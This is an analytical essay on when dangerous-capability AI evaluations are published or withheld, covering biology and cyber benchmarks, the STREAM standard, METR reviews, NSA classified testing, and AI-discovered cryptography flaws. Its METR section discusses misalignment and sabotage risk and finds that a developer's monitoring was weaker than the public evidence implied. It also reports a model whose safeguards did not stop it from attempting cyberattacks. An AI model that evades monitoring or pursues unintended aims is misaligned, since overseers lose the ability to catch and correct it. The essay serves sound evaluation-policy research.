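The main objection to judging each item by its content is that harmless items can be dangerous together. The US government made this argument about public facts in the *Progressive* case, and it also applies to WMDP. The experts judged the questions one at a time, but the team had organized them around the stages of an attack, from the first idea to the final use. Li and colleagues warn that the benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use".

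Checking questions separately can miss their combined risk. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a reviewer approves any question that raises the chance of success at one stage by no more than 25%. Five questions that each raise the chance at a different stage by 20% would all pass, but together they would multiply the attacker's overall chance of success by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5.

Reviewers also cannot check every combination of questions. The 1,273 biology questions form 809,628 pairs and about 343 million groups of three. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for users who access unusual combinations of datasets, but this works only if the owner controls access, because nobody can monitor what people do with a test they have already downloaded.

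This objection matters more when the collection would be hard to assemble without the test. Many of WMDP's biology questions come from open-access papers, and Li and colleagues think even a low-skilled person could find much of the more practical material through routine searches. For such material, the test saves an attacker some reading but reveals nothing new. The objection is stronger for SecureBio's virology questions, because they bring together practical knowledge that experts have rarely written down.

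Testers can also reduce the risk without withholding the whole test. A reviewer can't check 809,628 pairs of questions, but can read all the questions about one stage together, then consider what someone would gain from having every stage. If publishing the full set would be too risky, the owner can publish the questions for some stages and withhold the rest. The WMDP team did something similar when it decided not to add questions about releasing potential pandemic pathogens, beyond what its questions on historical attacks already covered.

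## What does withholding cost in outside checking?

When an owner keeps a test private, outsiders can't spot broken questions or tell whether the tester tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from cyber tests, because researchers can rerun the public ones without permission.

### Faults that researchers found in public cyber tests

Scores on InterCode-CTF, the set of high school hacking puzzles, depended heavily on who ran the test. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their models solved 29% of the tasks, and another team then reached 72%. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reported 95% later that year, using a simple agent, better prompting and several attempts at each task. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the teams used different models and didn't all attempt the same tasks. Still, the last team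 used ordinary methods, which suggests that earlier testers had missed much of what models could do. A government that relied on the first score might have thought models were years away from solving these puzzles.

Broken tasks also distort scores. If 15 out of 100 tasks are impossible to solve, a perfect model scores 85%, and a reader may conclude that it could still improve. Leaving tasks out can raise scores instead. Anthropic reported 100% on Cybench for Claude Mythos Preview, but its systems could run only 35 of the 40 challenges. If the model had failed the other five, its score on the full set would have been 87.5%. Because Cybench is public, anyone with access to the model and a working setup can run the missing five.

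Scoring rules can be wrong too. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of common faults in tests of AI agents, and applied it to CVE-Bench, a public test in which models attack web applications with known flaws. Fixing the faults they found cut the benchmark's overestimate of performance by 33%. Some of CVE-Bench's developers helped write the checklist, so they were partly checking their own work, but outsiders can check the corrections.

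Weak testing made models look safer than they were, while faulty scoring made them look more dangerous. A reader therefore can't correct for the errors in an unaudited test by assuming the true score is a bit higher.

Outsiders have no such check on private cyber tests such as OpenAI's Sandbox Bench and Irregular's FrontierCyber.

### Which biology tests say most about risk

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg could clearly interpret only the results of these question sets, because they could usually look at sample questions.

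The table shows the three most common sets. LAB-Bench is the FutureHouse collection that includes ProtocolQA, and the Virology Capabilities Test is SecureBio's.

| Test | What it measures | Ho and Berg's view in June 2025 | Access to the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber | Often resembles a science quiz; largely saturated | Public |
| LAB-Bench | General research tasks in biology | Less challenging and more artificial; largely saturated | Largely public |
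| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | Substantially more informative; not saturated | Private, but developers can use it with SecureBio's permission |

The test that Ho and Berg considered most informative is therefore the one that outsiders can't freely rerun. They preferred it because it covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down, that is relevant to making animal viruses. ProtocolQA, by contrast, tests whether models can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

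More realistic questions make a test more useful, but they also reveal more to an attacker. Some conflict between measuring risk and allowing outside checks is therefore probably unavoidable.

The loss of outside checking is less severe than the table suggests, though. SecureBio publicly described its test, including how the questions work and how well virologists do on them, which was enough for Ho and Berg to compare it with the other two. They could not do the same for tests that companies barely describe, so outsiders would not know if a company had a better test than SecureBio's.

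### Omissions that hazard doesn't explain

Ho and Berg were more critical of the other biological tests, where they could do little more than take the companies' word. Their main example is a trial from the system card for Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic measured how many times better people did with the model than with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, and a fivefold improvement would have indicated "significant additional risk".

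Five times 25% is 125%, so a model could reach the threshold only if scores can go above 100%. If they stop at 100%, the largest possible improvement is four times. The card didn't give the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether any model could reach the threshold.

Knowing the top of a scoring scale seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Ho and Berg accept that hazard is a valid reason to withhold some details, such as the full grading rubric, but doubt that it explains everything the companies left out. They also found information lacking on who did the red-teaming and how hard testers tried to bring out a model's abilities. Results on InterCode-CTF show that this effort can change a score a great deal.

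Private tests also make it hard to compare companies. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Outsiders couldn't tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, even though the two companies' models were about equally capable overall. The UK's AI Security Institute and RAND had compared models from several developers, but some comparisons didn't name the models. Ho and Berg found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

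How much the missing details mattered depends on the decision they were meant to support. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a serious risk. Ho and Berg largely agreed with that decision, even though they thought the evidence for the risk was weak. If Anthropic had used the same trial to argue that the model was safe, it would have been a much bigger problem that the trial's threshold might be unreachable.

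Ho and Berg note that skeptics put most weight on hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. A written test can't measure those, no matter how many people check it, so publishing every question wouldn't have settled the argument either.

### STREAM, a reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for what a developer should report about a chemical or biological benchmark so that outsiders can judge it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

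| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent |
| Construction and grading | 9 | How many items the test has, and who checked the grading rules |
| Bringing out the model's ability | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| The model's performance | 3 | How many times testers ran the test, and the margin of uncertainty |
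| Comparison with people | 5 | Who the human participants were and how well they did |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. The three for AI graders don't apply if human experts grade the answers, and the two for tests without a human comparison don't apply if the test has one. A test with both expert graders and a human comparison therefore has to meet 23 criteria. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only the minimum.

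Only one of the criteria requires the developer to print a sample question and answer, and to say whether the sample is typical of the test. The developer can black out major parts. McCaslin and colleagues' invented example leaves out the pathogen's name and roughly 1,050 words of the answer. The reader can still see that the question calls for a detailed laboratory procedure and is of about average difficulty.

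Other details, including the threat model, can be sensitive. A developer loses no credit for leaving them out if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. McCaslin and colleagues call this statement an attestation.

McCaslin and colleagues graded several real model reports while drafting the standard, to find unclear wording rather than to rank companies. They also had five people score the same two reports to see whether the five sets of grades agreed.

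OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra would probably do well on many of STREAM's criteria, but its score on threat scenarios is less certain. STREAM calls for at least the type of attacker, the route to harm and the capability that would enable it. OpenAI withheld the details but showed them to some trusted outsiders. The card would get full credit for this only if one of those outsiders had vouched for the scenarios in the card.

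McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge one large gap in the standard. It covers only how well a test is reported, so a company could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test. Readers would at least have enough information to see that the test was useless. The Claude Opus 4 trial would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had reported the range of scores.

Some of STREAM's creators work at SecureBio, which supplies private tests, or at METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. Both organizations could write the attestations that the standard calls for. That is a reason to watch who writes them, but it doesn't count against the standard's criteria.

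McCaslin and colleagues wrote the first version of STREAM for chemistry and biology but thought it would be relatively straightforward to extend it to cyber. That seems right, because few of the criteria are specific to biology. Under one criterion, which would already have been useful for Cybench, testers who run only some of a test's items should report how many items the full test has and how they chose the subset.

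### What METR learned from private access

The reliability of an attestation depends on the reviewer's access. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with different kinds of access, but it examined model behavior and the pace of research, not weapons.

The review that bears most directly on withholding is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), which was based on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently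 ruling out misalignment".

Some examples Anthropic left out of the public version made Jurkovic and colleagues think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could also have concluded that the risk was low, but while trusting the monitoring too much. That mistake would matter more with the next model, because limited capability stops being a protection as models improve.

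Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments and did not change its conclusions. But readers know this only because METR told them. A company with a veto could have stopped a harsher review without anyone outside finding out.

Reviewers can also question the developer and get access to its internal systems. For a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Abdullahi (2026) reported that by October, Anthropic was giving METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems.

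METR's most detailed work so far is on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

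Readers can't recompute that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason would apply equally to a test unrelated to weapons.

With this access, METR also came to doubt one of Anthropic's safety judgments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

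METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When little is missing, one sentence can be enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that nothing important to its conclusions was redacted except where noted. A group testing AI for weapons risks could publish the same kind of sentence without revealing hazardous details, and readers would know whether the missing material mattered.

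Private access also makes the reviewer depend on the company, a problem that someone who downloads Cybench doesn't have. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

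### Disclosure to government

Governments seem well suited to review weapons tests. Their experts can have security clearances, they can compare several companies on the same questions, and they don't sell models. Ho and Berg thought outsiders might reasonably trust tests by the British and US government institutes, SecureBio or RAND more than a company's own. Developers have almost no alternative to government review for questions about nuclear weapons design, because the law prevents them from showing those questions to the public.

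A body that both writes a test and judges the result can miss its own omissions. The National Nuclear Security Administration did both for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. If its experts had left one kind of dangerous conversation off their list of warning signs, Anthropic would not have trained the classifier to catch it, and the test prompts would not have included it. The published detection rate of 94.8% would have been just as high, and only someone with a different list could have found the gap.

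An agency may also have aims that conflict with its role as a tester. In cyber, for example, the National Security Agency uses software flaws for spying. An agency's testing can also be at risk for reasons unrelated to safety, as the nuclear tests of Claude have been since the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic.

Disclosure to government is still much better than no disclosure, particularly if the agency publishes a verdict. But an agency that reports only to its own superiors gives outsiders nothing to check, and it may never learn of its own mistakes.

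### Checking a test without publishing it

Outsiders can still do a fair amount of checking when the test items stay private. The owner of a test can run it separately and compare results with the developer, as SecureBio did for Astra. The two scores agreed closely, so a gross error in either run is unlikely, although a wrong answer in the key would affect both.

A reviewer can look for wrong answers by reading a random sample of the questions. If 5% of the questions in a large test are faulty, the chance that a sample of 60 contains none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A reviewer who checks 60 questions carefully and finds no faults can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the test is faulty. A biologist could do this in a secure room and publish only the result.

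Keeping a test private removes the chance that an outsider whom nobody thought to invite will find a problem with it. Suppose 20 teams use a public test and each has a 10% chance of noticing a certain fault. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one team notices it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A single reviewer with private access might have a 50% chance. Three such reviewers would bring the chance to 87.5%, almost the same as the 20 teams, but only if they worked independently and didn't share blind spots. These figures are illustrative, and no one has measured the real ones.

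A few well-chosen reviewers could therefore replace much of the public checking of a biological or chemical test, as long as the company can't veto what they publish. Reviewers of a nuclear test would all need clearances, but some could come from outside the team that wrote it. For example, Livermore's experts criticized the Nth Country Experiment from inside the laboratory, though the public still can't read most of what they wrote.

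## Do cyber tests close as models grow more dangerous?

AI models became much better at attacking real systems in 2026, so the year is a good test of the explanations. In 2024, the Cybench team released everything, partly because models were weak. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in real software. If disclosure depends on the hazard, cyber testers should have become more secretive since 2024, at least about tests that involve real systems. If it depends on the customs of their field, they should have stayed open unless a secretive agency took over.

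In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, took over part of the testing. This makes the secrecy around the tests harder to interpret. It may only reflect the NSA's practice of keeping most of its work secret, but the growing danger of the models may be why the NSA got involved. To separate the two explanations, it helps to look at when the secrecy began, what it covers, and whether testers outside the NSA also became more secretive.

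### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers, with roughly these steps:

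1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model's cyber capabilities are above a threshold.
3. If they are, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their defenses.

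The order explicitly does not authorize a licensing requirement. It lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some results could reach people outside the government.

The order does not include the threshold. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, from the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified process with the EU's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk tiers. Cooley also advises developers to assess whether their models might meet the threshold, which is hard to do without knowing what it is.

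The danger justifies some of this secrecy. A serious test of attacks on real systems may include unpatched flaws, and classifying the test also keeps it out of training data. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. OpenAI publishes its own definition of Critical cyber capability, which seems unlikely to help a hacker.

The timing gives some support to the idea that cyber tests are classified out of custom. Biden's 2024 memorandum ordered the NSA to run classified cyber tests when even the best models failed most of Cybench's puzzles, so the government wanted classified tests well before models were very dangerous. The NSA gained more authority over testing in 2026. Under Biden's memorandum, the Department of Commerce led voluntary cyber testing before a model's release. Under Trump's order, the NSA's director decides which models count, and Commerce is one of several departments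 that the agencies consult. The NSA's tests are probably classified because of its habits, but it probably gained so much control over them because models were becoming more dangerous.

### The unpublished framework

The government apparently finished the framework on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that a White House official had confirmed its completion. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). That would go beyond the order's 30-day access, which applies only to models above the threshold. But the NSA can't tell which models are above the threshold without testing some that turn out to be below it.

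The White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that large companies had previewed the framework, while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

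The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce its Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, as it announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

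The refusal came in a letter dated October 30 and was reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and its accompanying index. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31.

By then, Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four things:

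- the text of the framework
- the terms that companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse connected with the program
- the identities of the trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

None of these is a test question or a model's score. The partners' names could reasonably be withheld for security, because an attacker who wanted early access to a powerful model might break into one of those companies. But a description of the program's legal authority wouldn't help a hacker. The government maintained that it couldn't separate out and release even part of any record.

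It withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information (Exemption 1), information that another law protects (Exemption 3), and privileged communications within the government (Exemption 5). Exemption 5 usually protects officials' ability to deliberate and get legal advice in private, whether or not the subject is dangerous. This refusal is the clearest case in 2026 of secrecy that the hazard doesn't explain. It fits both the habits of a secretive agency and the third explanation, in which the government is an owner protecting its own interests.

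### Why the order covers only cyber

The order's testing provisions don't mention biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. This omission is hard to reconcile with the view that disclosure depends on how severe the hazard is. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their recent models as capable of giving dangerous help with biological weapons, and the harm from a pathogen is usually much harder to repair than the harm from a software flaw. If the government had designed classified testing around the worst outcomes, it should have included biological weapons.

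Defenders of the hazard explanation can reasonably point out that cyber capabilities were improving very quickly in early 2026, so the government may have started with the most urgent problem. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber but only High in biology. Biologists were also already keeping most of their test questions private, so the government had less to close.

The second reply explains only the secrecy. The order also lets the government examine a model before release, which would be just as useful for biological risks. Officials may have built the new process for cyber partly because of the danger and partly because they already had an agency that could run it. The NSA has a large technical staff, secure facilities and long experience of finding flaws in software.

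The government had other arrangements that covered more domains, so the order's omission of biology doesn't show that biological testing is open or that nobody does it.

### Classified testing beyond the order

A month before the order, the Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the center test models before and after release and "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May 5, 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not include the results.

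Testers in any domain can use a classified environment to stop the company from seeing secret questions, as the nuclear testers did with Claude. The May agreements were not limited to cyber, so the government could also use them for classified biological or chemical tests. This weakens the objection that officials singled out cyber.

Experts from other agencies can join these evaluations through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which Commerce's center chairs. The taskforce covers nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part,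 according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The government founded TRAINS in November 2024 as part of carrying out Biden's memorandum, so it wasn't a response to the models of 2026 either. It could also spread inherited secrecy rules to fields that never had them. Under the ordinary rules, a document that contains classified information must carry that classification, whoever wrote the rest of it. If a biologist and a weapons laboratory develop a test together and the laboratory contributes something secret, the biologist can't publish that part. Radiological testing seems to have picked up the secrecy of nuclear testing in a similar way.

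But joint testing doesn't have to be closed. The agencies could write separate classified and unclassified sets of questions and publish the scores on the unclassified set. The May agreements allow classified tests but don't require every test to be classified, so they are consistent with secrecy caused by either the hazard or the agencies' customs.

### The NSA as both author and judge

The most detailed criticism of the order is the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu. The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors.

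The first testers to use InterCode-CTF missed much of what models could do, which suggests that errors are quite likely. If the NSA's staff made the same mistake, they might rate a dangerous model below the threshold, and no outside team could rerun the test to catch the error.

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense designate qualified federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term agreements. Federal agencies with security clearances would keep the final decision. The proposal is modeled on FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. The centers already have secure facilities, and because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would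 assess.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. Currently, a hospital or power company that is turned down has no public standard to cite.

The proposal would improve the process without releasing any dangerous material, although an extra assessor would add time and cost. Its weak point is that the assessors may not be independent enough from the government. The Department of Defense, the NSA's parent department, would choose them, and many already work with the agencies they would be checking. They would probably be good at finding a broken task or a flawed scoring rule, but less likely to object publicly if the NSA kept too much secret. A published statement from the assessor, like the attestations in the STREAM standard, would give outsiders some evidence that the check had happened.

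### The public assessment of Kimi K3

Some government cyber testing remained public. On July 23, seven weeks after Trump signed the order, CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish its weights by July 27.

The testers used ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's public benchmark of browser flaws, and The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. To complete the simulation, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

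| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave the model full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The 76% average comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without gaining full control because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. It still did better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in cyber, which scored 24% and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

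Even one complete attack in ten attempts matters, because an attacker can keep trying. If Kimi K3 succeeds in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. But ten attempts are too few to estimate that rate well. One success in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%.

CAISI and its British partner disclosed limits of their tests. The simulated network had no defenders and included a deliberately built attack route, and the test didn't penalize actions that would have triggered alarms. The testers also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models drew on more kinds of task. On their scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so a model with a 50% chance on a task would have about a 91% chance if its rating were 400 points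 higher.

The testers even reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop attacks. An attacker might welcome that information, but could have discovered it by asking the model for help. Defenders needed the warning because nobody could recall the weights after their release. The UK institute examined how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber in another public study. It concluded that defenders had "a short window to prepare" before today's leading capabilities might become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

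The assessment therefore fits both main explanations. The testers shared their results openly, as is usual in computer security, and doing so probably did little harm in this case. The assessment counts against a simpler version of the hazard view, in which every cyber result becomes secret once models can attack real systems.

The assessment covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in detail but did not name the top US models in the comparison, and neither explanation accounts well for that omission. Naming them would hardly have helped an attacker, since companies publish cyber scores for their own models. It seems likelier that the testers were protecting the companies, perhaps because the companies had given them private access. A government also has an interest in publicizing a foreign competitor's bad result, so the assessment is weak evidence of how open the same testers would be about a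 dangerous American model.

In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it also planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Outsiders can use the public results from July as a baseline to check whether the reduction is real, which they couldn't do if the test had been classified. The public assessment may not have influenced Moonshot's decision.

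University researchers have also continued to build cyber tests openly. The Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes two of them. Researchers at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and UC Santa Barbara led ExploitGym, which has models attack known flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models have to get past realistic security measures and retrieve a secret.

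The custom of openness has continued even though these tests are much closer to real attacks than Cybench's puzzles. However, they use flaws that are already known, while OpenAI kept its tests on unpatched software private. Custom can explain why university researchers still publish, but the hazard better explains which tests are kept private.

### The dispute over cryptography

The hardest case came on December 5, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind cryptography while testing unreleased models. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and much else on the internet, and it relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve in practice.

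The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They told the public that the weaknesses existed but posed no immediate threat and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Those standards are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

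They also didn't identify the affected algorithms, which made two government notices from December 2 hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares the two. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Outsiders can't check whether both are true, though they could be if, for instance, an attack would be devastating but still needs enormous computing power.

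The hazard explains well why the methods were withheld. Replacing cryptography throughout the internet takes years, and even a complete replacement can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to switch their own systems but don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Most defenders also don't need to know how an attack works, because they would be advised to move to the post-quantum standards either way. Publishing the method would therefore help attackers a lot and most defenders very little. The main exception is independent cryptographers, who would need the details to check that the new standards are unaffected.

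On November 30, Anthropic published other AI-discovered results on lattice cryptography, the basis of some post-quantum methods. In a December 4 article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026) writes that the new attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use today. Within about a week, then, Anthropic published an impractical attack and withheld findings that affected cryptography in current use. Both sets of findings came from the same field, so the field's customs can't explain the difference.

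*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The agency was also considering requiring security clearances and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

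VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the testing is less voluntary in practice than the June order suggests. However, his evidence comes from unnamed sources, and he doesn't identify the models.

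Officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. But the proposals also suit the NSA's interests as a codebreaking agency, because seeing a new weakness first would help it spy, even if publishing that weakness would do little harm. The request to pause could reflect both the hazard and the NSA's habits, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

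Goldwasser supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so stopping the attempts would leave them with less reason to trust it. She also thinks nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

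The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the last point more bluntly, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the anonymous sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and also apply to cryptography, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the lead. This makes a long pause hard to justify, although a short one might still give defenders time to prepare.

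The companies' position is less clear. In their statement, they cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research and didn't mention a pause. In a podcast interview released the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results.

If the NSA does require clearances, cyber testing would resemble nuclear testing in one respect. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work because the government had classified it. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed clearances to read their own notes for much the same reason. But they worked under the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress has passed no comparable law for mathematics. In the 1990s, the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs but eventually failed.
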